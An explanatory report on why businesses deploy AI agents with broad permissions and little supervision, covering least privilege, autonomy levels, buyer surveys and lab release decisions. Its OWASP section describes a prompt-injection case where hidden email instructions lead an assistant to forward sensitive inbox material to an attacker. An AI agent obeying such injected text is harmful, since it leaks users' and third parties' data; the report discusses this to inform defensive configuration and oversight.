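# Business demand for autonomous AI agents with broad permissions, and the responsibility of buyers

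## What does a business hand over when it deploys an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through other software and choosing its own next steps. Businesses buy agents to do work that employees would otherwise do, such as answering customers, writing code or processing invoices. An agent saves its buyer more labour when it runs without supervision and can reach many company systems, but both features also increase the damage it can do. A single agent usually involves several companies, and people outside all of them can be harmed. Whether responsibility lies with the business that granted the access or with the companies that built and sold the agent depends largely on what the business handed over and which settings it could have chosen differently.

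### How an agent works

Most people know the underlying technology as a chatbot. A person types a question, a large language model writes a reply, and the person decides what to do with it. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), from Anthropic, the lab that trains the Claude models, distinguishes assistants like this, which respond to specific prompts, from agents. An agent pursues a task once someone has given it a goal, and it directs its own use of tools.

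The mechanical difference is that an agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for Codex, the company's agent for writing software. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a search of a mailbox. For a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off many such rounds, which stop when the model produces a closing message. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is over.

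A language model on its own can only produce text. To change a record or send a payment, it needs tools, and those tools need credentials, such as a password, key or token, to prove to the mail server or database which account is calling. Because an agent acts through these tools, its output is more than its message, as OpenAI points out. A coding agent's main output is the code it has changed on someone's machine, and its closing message is a short summary of those changes. Similarly, a manager who reads "all invoices matched" has seen only the agent's summary of its work.

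Some company software has no API for an agent to call. An agent can still operate it through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, which the industry calls computer use. This is convenient for a buyer with old systems, but it gives the agent broad access, because the agent controls a whole desktop and can open anything the logged-in account can.

### One task and its permissions

At a hypothetical manufacturer, an accounts clerk reconciles supplier invoices every month, which means checking that each bill matches what the company ordered, what arrived at the warehouse, and what the books and the bank show as owed or paid. An agent would need eight permissions to do this job, where a permission is something a system lets the agent do. For each of the eight, a broader permission would also work.

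| Step | Permission the step needs | Wider grant that would also work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the invoices | Read messages and attachments in the invoices mailbox | Read, send and delete mail in every mailbox the clerk can open |
| Look up the order | Read purchase orders | Create and change purchase orders |
| Check that the goods arrived | Read delivery records | Edit stock levels |
| Check terms and bank details | Read the supplier file | Change a supplier's bank details |
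| Check past payments | Read the bank statement | Start payments |
| Record a match | Mark an invoice as matched in the ledger | Post, alter or delete any ledger entry |
| Report mismatches | Write to one folder | Write to the whole shared drive |
| Query a mismatch | Save a draft email to the supplier | Send email to anyone |

Five of the narrow permissions are read-only, and the other three let the agent write only things that a clerk can easily undo. Most of the wider grants add nothing to the reconciliation. They are attractive because one powerful account covers every row and somebody in IT can set it up in an afternoon. In the last row, though, the wider grant lets the agent send its own queries, which saves the clerk time, so a buyer has reason to want it as well as to worry about it.

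For half a century, computer security has had a rule for this situation called least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* among their principles for systems that many people share. Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They illustrated the general problem with an airline, where a reservations clerk doesn't need to print the full passenger list but a boarding gate clerk does. They did not treat their principles as absolute, and regarded a violation of one as a symptom of possible trouble that calls for a careful review of the design.

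The paper's glossary also describes the "principal", the entity to which a system grants authorizations, as the unit of accountability, so it matters which account a buyer gives an agent. If the manufacturer's agent logs in as the accounts clerk, the ledger will show the agent's entries as the clerk's. Giving the agent its own account takes a little more effort, but the ledger will then attribute its entries correctly.

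### Three settings, and three ways to set them too wide

The buyer in this example decides which tools the agent has, what each tool may do, and how often a person must approve a step. These three decisions correspond closely to the causes of excessive agency, a term from OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses many security teams work from. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. The document traces this vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy.

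Functionality is excessive when the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that the task doesn't require. OWASP's examples include a document reader that can also modify and delete documents, and a plugin that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to disconnect. Permissions are excessive when a tool reaches another system through an account with more access than the tool needs. A tool that only needs to read a database may use an account that can also update, insert and delete records, or a tool meant to serve one employee may use a privileged account that can open everyone's files. Autonomy is excessive when the agent takes a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without a person confirming it.

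The distinction between functionality and permissions matters because functionality is limited in the tool itself, while permissions are limited in the system the tool calls. OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions (prompt injection). The model has no reliable way to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, so it searches the inbox for sensitive material and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that can only read mail, by logging in with a read-only token so that the mail server refuses to send, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. The invoices mailbox is exposed to the same attack because its purpose is to receive documents from outside.

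Instructions in a prompt do not limit an agent's permissions. A buyer can write "never change bank details" into the prompt, and the model will probably comply, but nothing in the supplier file enforces it. OWASP therefore recommends that the downstream system check every request against its own rules rather than let the model decide what it may do. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition of the list also advises against relying on hidden instructions as the only control on authorization. Logs and limits on the number of actions per hour are useful too, though OWASP counts them as ways to contain damage rather than prevent it.

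Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third in the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP (2026) says it based the new ranking on expert judgement and thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so he has a commercial interest in emphasising this risk, but the change in rank does not depend on his statement.

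How often a person should approve an agent's actions depends mostly on whether those actions can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how it is delegated. It calls for stricter safeguards on irreversible actions, such as emailing an outsider, deleting a database or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. For the manufacturer, this suggests an approval prompt (a request that a person allow one specific action) before any message leaves the company or any money moves, but none for the hundreds of look-ups in between.

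### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or checking its steps. Engineers have graded it for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. It keeps the model, tools and request the same at every level to show that a developer can choose autonomy separately from capability. The invoice task can also stay the same at all five levels.

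At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The clerk does the reconciliation and asks the agent for help with tasks such as summarising a long invoice or suggesting a spreadsheet formula. The agent may offer suggestions but does nothing until the clerk accepts them.

At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and the clerk edits it. They then divide the work, with the agent matching the routine domestic invoices and the clerk handling those in foreign currencies. The clerk can see the agent's work throughout and take over any part of it.

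At level 3, the user is a *consultant* and the agent leads. It plans and runs the reconciliation for longer periods and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences, such as whether a difference of a few cents counts as a mismatch. The clerk can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over.

At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed alone. The agent reconciles the whole month and contacts the clerk if it lacks a login for one supplier's portal, or if company rules require a signature on a correction above a certain sum. Feng and colleagues warn that a person with little else to do in the process may approve requests without reading them.

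At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent matches invoices, disputes errors with suppliers and issues payments. The clerk can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field's definitions, notes that some researchers grade autonomy by the agent's performance on tasks and others by its role towards the user. The user-centred scale suits the question of responsibility better, because people decide what role an agent has.

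The autonomy scale does not measure danger, however. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is an agent's capacity to act and depends on its tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy but little agency, and poses little danger. (OWASP's "excessive agency" is broader and covers both.) Agents with less autonomy but more agency matter more to a buyer. An agent that can make payments may nominally be at level 4, but if the approver always clicks yes, it carries much the same risk as one at level 5.

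Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research advise organisations to consider an agent's deployment context as well as its tools and permissions, particularly whether a failure could spread to connected systems. An agent working in a ledger that feeds an automatic payment run is riskier than one working in a ledger that feeds a monthly report.

### Who controls which setting

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. It warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Different parties control these layers.

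The lab trains the model, which shapes how capable it is, how well it resists hidden instructions and how readily it stops to ask. The maker of the agent product builds the harness, selects the tools that come with the product, sets the default number of approval prompts and decides whether a customer can turn them off. The lab and the maker are often the same company, as with Codex, but they need not be. Even the Codex harness can run on other models, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). Infrastructure providers supply the cloud servers, mail systems, databases and accounting software that the agent acts on. They determine how finely a customer can divide permissions, whether a deletion needs a second confirmation and how long a backup lasts.

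The buyer, whom the law often calls the deployer, decides which tasks to give the agent, which systems to connect it to, which account it uses and, within the product's options, when a person must approve its actions. Employees set the day-to-day goals and answer the approval prompts. Whether they can also connect new tools or switch off the prompts depends on the product and on what the buyer allows. Third parties, such as the manufacturer's suppliers, control none of these settings, but the agent handles their invoices, and an error may delay their payment or expose their bank details.

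The buyer's control is therefore real but limited. Feng and colleagues address their levels to developers, because developers build in the pause, the takeover button or the off-switch. A buyer also cannot select a read-only mailbox token that the mail provider does not offer. It can, however, choose another product, withhold a system from the agent or keep a task with the clerk. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation always involves assigning authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. The manufacturer can give an agent authority over its ledger, but software cannot pay compensation or answer to a supplier, so accountability has to rest with some of the people and companies around the agent.

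It is easiest to argue that a buyer shares responsibility when it gave the agent more authority than the work justified. Autonomy counts as unnecessary here if someone could remove some of the agent's access or independence with a loss smaller than the expected harm this would prevent, including harm to third parties.

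## How much autonomy do businesses ask for, and why?

Researchers and vendors survey managers about what they would let an agent do, and the companies that supply agents can see which settings people choose. In the surveys, managers mostly want agents that act alone within limits, and many worry about agents with too much access. In practice, people switch off approval prompts as they get used to an agent, and many agents use the login of whoever set them up.

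### What managers say they would allow

In July and August 2026, the trade publication VentureBeat asked its readers whether their companies let agents change production systems, the live software that customers and staff depend on, based on automated tests alone, with no human reviewer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents at companies with autonomous agents, the share that either allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

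The samples are small and made up of readers or panel members who chose to answer. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, and 16% of them worked at companies with no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on fewer than 120 people. The July and August respondents were also different people. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but this doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell even further among those final purchasers, from 88% to 61%. Plumb does not claim to know the cause. The survey came before the September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, so the essay cannot have caused the drop.

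July's figure may also have been unusually high. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* gives 66% for VentureBeat's June survey of 157 people. The comparable August figure is 47% if the June percentage covers all respondents, and 56% if it covers only companies with agents. August is the lowest of the three months either way, but three surveys of changing groups of volunteers are weak evidence of a trend.

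In the June survey, only 5% of respondents fully trusted the automated tests they were willing to rely on. According to Machine Learning Times, the weakness they mentioned most was that test results don't match what happens in the real world. Relying on an imperfect test can still be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, and in August, the companies that already allowed unreviewed changes did so for specific low-risk agents or changes.

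Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) announced a survey that the company paid for. Caylent builds and runs systems on Amazon's cloud and is a services partner of Anthropic, so it gains when large firms adopt agents. Its pollster, Censuswide, questioned 200 senior leaders at North American organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The 98% in the title are those who could accept autonomous changes in production under some set of conditions. That is a low bar, because the alternative was to say that no safeguard would ever be enough.

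The same 200 leaders were much more cautious about a concrete case. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* reports that only 8.5% preferred an agent that handles an incident from start to finish and leaves people to review it afterwards. The most popular arrangement it reports, at 30.5%, was an agent that raises the alarm while a person decides what to do. Another 23.5% would let the agent attempt a repair that a person could override. The guardrails the leaders wanted include approval gates, so some of the changes counted as autonomous in the headline figure could still need a person's approval.

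Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a much larger survey, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fifty-nine percent said their teams' chatbots and virtual agents can either work without regular checks within set rules or complete a process without anyone's approval. This is weak evidence that most companies favor autonomous agents, because 56% gave the same answer about robotic process automation, older software that repeats a fixed script, and nobody expects a person to approve each step of a script. Pogorelec also points out that these are managers' beliefs about what their teams run.

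In the survey, 45% of respondents ranked strong governance and access controls among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. But 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation if the company is to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted approval and monitoring to work better. It is reasonable to want sign-off that is both quicker and more reliable, but hard to achieve with human reviewers. Pogorelec names no sponsor for the survey but quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade.

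Managers expect agents to become more independent, but they also expect people to stay involved. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans overseeing them, and 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 42% of respondents trusted agents to lead software development under human oversight. The research firm Material conducted that survey of more than 500 American technical leaders in late 2025. Both surveys found a large demand for supervision, even though Deloitte and Anthropic sell to the people they surveyed.

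### Buyers worry about wide access but often grant it

Buyers can want an agent to work unsupervised without wanting it to have access to every system, and when researchers ask specifically about access, buyers mostly describe it as a problem. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, commissioned AlphaSights to survey 150 IT and security decision-makers for its *Survey* (2026). Of the respondents, 80% cited over-privileged access, 83% cited data leaks, and 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta calls the first two "barriers" to adoption in its summary but "concerns" in the body of the article, and concerns don't necessarily stop anyone from buying. When renewing software contracts, 98% would consider controls on agents to some degree, but only 17% called them a significant requirement.

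Buyers take fewer precautions than their worries would suggest. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, which Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, a company that also sells security products. In the survey, 48.5% felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least-privilege access. At least about one in six were therefore very confident without using least-privilege access. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) similarly reports that, in a study by the software company Syskit, only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

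Security vendors have an obvious reason to publish findings like these, and permissions get less weight in some surveys with other sponsors. In Anthropic's survey of technical leaders, the main obstacles were integration with existing systems (46%), cost (43%) and access to good data (42%). Part of the difference may come from who answered, since security chiefs are responsible for controlling access. But in CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), 34% of 500 senior executives chose security and governance as the main factor in comparing agent platforms, more than chose any other factor. Return on investment came last at 2%. CrewAI isn't neutral either, because it sells a platform for building agents and advertises its governance features, but its survey shows that security companies aren't the only ones to find buyers who care about security.

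### What people do with the settings

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, allow a more direct check. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

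Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that newcomers check every action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

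This interpretation is plausible, but the data allow others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely someone is watching. People who dislike handing over control may also stop before reaching 750 sessions, so part of the rise may reflect who stays rather than what they learn. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without intervening.

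By the summer, approval prompts had lost more ground. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026, when 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any approval prompts. Some 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some of these commands through unasked, and many of the rules were wide enough to permit almost any action. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. (The 25% and the February figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise or a fall between them.)

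In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, so the user no longer has to approve routine steps. Administrators who had already set a company-wide default kept it. On Enterprise plans and through cloud providers, auto mode stayed optional at first to give administrators time to review it, and in October Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before switching their default too. A small firm on the Team plan may therefore have an agent that asks for approval less often than it did in July, although nobody at the firm requested this. Usage figures from after August will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default, so they will be a poorer guide to what buyers want.

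These figures are mostly about developers. A developer who starts a session in bypass mode is choosing for one project on one machine, often without the knowledge of whoever signed the company's contract. Software is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in fields like law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as producing it.

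Anthropic's data on its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, come closer to business use. Of almost a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. This is an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on minimally complex ones. Software accounted for nearly half of the calls here too. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff later reviewed the results.

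### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concluded from the February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, labs could sell agents with much more autonomy without training a better model.

Anthropic's main evidence is the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that something besides better models was driving it, such as users' growing trust. Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, it cites METR, which measures how long a task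 AI systems can complete and estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

METR's estimate, however, is for a 50% success rate, and a manager who won't leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time is not under-using it. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is loose, since METR measures how long a person would need in a setting without real consequences, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users had grown quickly. The growth in turn length suggests that some users could have delegated more than they did, but it doesn't establish how much more would have been worth the risk, because success rates don't measure how much harm the failures do. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly claim that models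 can do more than people ask of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all earn money when customers delegate more.

### What companies put into service

The agents that companies build for regular use are more restrained than a coding tool on a developer's laptop. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners, 86 had systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes took more steps, so teams apparently reduce autonomy before deployment.

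Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan freely. One health-care agent, for example, always looks up the patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each step. Another agent diagnoses faults in live systems but can only file reports, which an engineer acts on. The one team that allowed open-ended exploration kept the agent in an isolated test environment and checked its work before release. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Without that control, the agents fail too often, and reliability was the developers' most common priority.

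The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put correctness ahead of security, and got security mostly as a by-product of restrictions meant to make agents reliable. For instance, an agent with read-only access can't damage anything. But it can still leak data, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

The study is about a year old, and its respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating its percentages as estimates for all agents. Newer surveys suggest that companies have since given agents more autonomy. Among VentureBeat's agent-deploying respondents, 32% already allowed some unreviewed production changes in August 2026, and 59.5% of Caylent's respondents reported agents that run autonomously in production. Neither survey counted steps, and Caylent's definition of "autonomously" includes agents that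 operate within defined guardrails. The same agent could therefore count as autonomous in Caylent's figures and as tightly supervised in Pan's.

### Labour savings and the cost of review

Businesses buy agents mainly to save working time. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on a task, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. In CrewAI's survey of executives, 75% reported a high or very high impact on time and 59% cited lower labour costs. The interviewed teams considered the cost of running even the best models negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the models save.

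This is also why supervision is unpopular. Suppose the clerk who reconciles a manufacturer's invoices costs $80,000 a year, and an agent can do the whole job for $20,000. If reviewing the agent's work takes $30,000 worth of someone's time each year, the saving falls from $60,000 to $30,000.

| | Clerk | Agent with a reviewer | Agent without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or agent's fee | $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
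| Reviewer's time | none | $30,000 | none |
| Total cost | $80,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving | none | $30,000 | $60,000 |

At the clerk's rate of pay, $30,000 buys three hours of checking per eight-hour day, which is little for a full-time job but still the largest item in the cost of the supervised agent. The manufacturer would save another $10,000 if the vendor halved its price, but $30,000 if it dropped the review. A manager under pressure to cut costs will notice the reviewer first. The budget includes the reviewer's cost every year but not the damage the reviewer prevents, some of which would have fallen on suppliers rather than on the manufacturer.

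The example leaves out money lost through errors and assumes that a business checks either every invoice or none. Checking one invoice in five might cost $6,000 and leave a saving of $54,000. Most buyers fall between these extremes, which fits the surveys better than the idea that managers want no oversight.

Review also limits how many agents a person can run. Someone who spends three hours on each agent can oversee fewer than three in an eight-hour day. Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may already have been more productive.

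### Tiresome prompts

An approval prompt takes only seconds to click, but someone has to be there to click it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, draws on interviews with staff at three companies. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four agents working in parallel and doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He once started an agent at ten in the evening and found three finished code changes in the morning. If the agent had needed approval at every step, it would have stopped at the first prompt after he left.

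Nuro was divided over approval prompts. Its engineers hated them, but the company thought letting engineers skip permissions outright was too great a security and legal risk. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic says prompt fatigue was also pushing engineers at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, towards bypassing the checks entirely. Claude Code's users approve 97% of what the agent asks to do, so their doubts about the value of the prompts are understandable.

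Anthropic chose these customers to advertise the product, so they are not typical. But even they kept manual control over some actions, which is more informative because the advertisement promotes giving that control up. Zhou reviews code comments that will go to other teams. Evan Magnussen of the health-care technology company Garner Health does not let the agent send messages to other people without approval. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". All three keep control over roughly those actions that affect someone else or are hard to undo.

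### Coarse credentials

The labour argument explains why buyers remove approval prompts better than it explains why they grant wide access. A reviewer costs money every day, but setting up a read-only login is usually a one-time task. Narrow permissions do cause some interruptions. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code was requesting missing credentials or access in 12% of the cases where it stopped on its own, and an employee who has answered a few of these requests may well grant everything at once. Mostly, though, wide access seems to come from the way companies hand out logins.

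Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that the company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Employees now build agents inside the sales, planning and automation tools they already use. Some platforms give the agent its own account, but often it runs on the employee's API key or on an OAuth grant, the standing permission a person gives one program to use another by clicking "allow". A sales manager's agent can then reach everything the manager can. The median organisation with any agents had seven, and more than half had them on at least two platforms, each with its own way of setting permissions.

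An agent that inherits an employee's access gets all of that employee's privileges, including any collected over years in several jobs. This access also tends to remain after the task is done. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), a report by the security vendor Delinea found that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access at the end of a session.

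Some IT leaders told Delinea that they use the employee's permissions to *limit* the agent. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also treated access controls that mirror the user's permissions as a safety measure. This is a restriction compared with giving the agent an administrator's account, but it still allows much more than the few, mostly read-only permissions that the invoice agent needs.

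Buyers cannot always limit an agent's permissions to what it needs. Okta advises software companies to replace "all-or-nothing" keys with permissions for particular tasks and resources, which implies that some companies still offer only all-or-nothing keys. When a product does offer narrower permissions, and the buyer gives the agent an employee's login because it was already there, the buyer is responsible for the excess access.

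"The buyer" may also be an employee acting alone. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had bypassed the approval process to use AI tools on work systems, although most knew that they needed approval. A company can therefore have agents that its purchasing department doesn't know about, even if the department asks for least privilege in every contract.

### Pressure from above

Managers can encourage this behaviour without intending to. A manager who sets targets for AI use rewards the employee who gets an agent running this week, and a request for narrower permissions may take longer than that. The available figures cover pressure in general, not formal targets. In Delinea's survey, 60% of employees said they had felt pressured to use AI tools with sensitive or confidential information without knowing whether they were allowed to. Managers are also under pressure, because a month-long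 review looks slow when a competitor approves agents in a day, and 87% of managers told Vanson Bourne that they need faster authorisation.

Companies can encourage employees to use agents without being careless. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, connected it to core systems such as customer records, and encouraged people to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. It also standardised the workflows and recorded what the agents did. Magnussen told Vorwerck that the same rollout without those records would have been very dangerous.

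### Failures too rare to teach caution

Even people who intend to be careful may not stay careful, because agents usually behave well. In January 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told developers that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours. He explained that the agent seemed to do reasonable things, and he expected that other users were giving in too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he worried that because failures are rare but possibly catastrophic, people would slide into "YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay". This is one anecdote, but it comes from someone who sells the product and was describing a weakness in how people, including him, use it.

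A hypothetical example shows why experience is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, and an employee gives it 5,000 tasks a year. She has about a 61% chance of going a year without serious damage. Each uneventful week makes the prompts seem more pointless, and if she turns them off, probably nothing bad will happen for a long time.

But with 200 such employees, her employer should expect about 100 serious failures a year, which is plenty to learn from if someone collects them. Many companies can't learn from them because they lack the records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

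## Does buyer demand make labs release agents sooner?

A lab that charges by usage earns more when its customers delegate more, so it has a reason to release autonomous products quickly. But demand makes labs release agents sooner only if they would have released the same products later, or after more safety work, had businesses wanted them less. We can't observe what labs would have done. If demand does speed up releases, though, we would expect labs to cite customers when they explain a release, releases to follow signs of demand, and labs to sometimes cut safety work short to meet it. Evidence of safety work cut short would be the strongest, because almost every company says customers wanted its new product, whatever its real reasons for releasing it.

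### Computer use and Operator

Anthropic added computer use to its API in October 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, so the first customers were developers and software companies. Anthropic's announcement named Asana, Canva and DoorDash among the companies already exploring the feature, which is some evidence of business interest. But the product still performed poorly, completing 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, using only screenshots.

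Anthropic also gave a reason for releasing early that had little to do with customers. In *Developing a computer use model* (2024), it argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models were too weak to need its stricter safeguards, so that it could find problems before the stakes rose. A lab that believed this would release early even if demand were low, though the argument is also convenient for a company with a product to sell.

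OpenAI took longer to release its agent. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's executives had told staff to expect Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January. On January 7, The Decoder relayed a report that worries about prompt injection had apparently delayed the launch. It added that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, had criticised Anthropic for releasing its own agent without proper safeguards. OpenAI released Operator on January 23, still within the month it had planned. If safety worries did delay the launch, they either did so before November or delayed it by only a few weeks.

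OpenAI had not solved the problem by then. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) lists prompt injection among the product's specific risks, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes OpenAI's admission that adversarial robustness was "still an open research problem". OpenAI relied partly on supervision, describing Operator as a research preview that would work under the user's direction and oversight. At first, it offered Operator only to individual American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan.

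Releasing Operator with a known weakness to prompt injection doesn't clearly show that OpenAI cut safety work short. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI thought prompt injection might never be fully solved, so a lab that waited for a complete solution might never sell a browsing agent. Evidence that OpenAI dropped a planned test or safeguard to keep to the January date would be stronger, but the reports about Operator don't describe this.

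The timing of some agent announcements looks more like rivalry than a response to buyers. Platformer notes that Google announced on a Wednesday that Gemini could carry out tasks across phone apps, and Perplexity and OpenAI both announced agents the next day. Customers' wishes don't change that fast. The three companies have similar technology and may have been ready at about the same time by coincidence, but each also had reason to avoid announcing after its competitors.

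In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. Subscribers on individual plans and the small-business Team plan got it before Enterprise customers did. OpenAI treated this more capable product as potentially dangerous in biology and added safeguards as a precaution. It was less forthcoming in October, when it launched the Atlas browser. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to the July document for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's security chief published a fuller explanation of the browser's defences only after the launch, though the company may have tested them beforehand.

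### Cowork and OpenClaw

Claude Cowork is the clearest case of users delegating work to an agent before a lab released a product for it. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as an agent for office work that reads and edits files on the user's computer. Anthropic said it built Cowork because developers who had bought Claude Code for programming had started using it for almost everything else. These users were mostly individual developers, however, and Anthropic first offered Cowork to individuals on its expensive Max plan.

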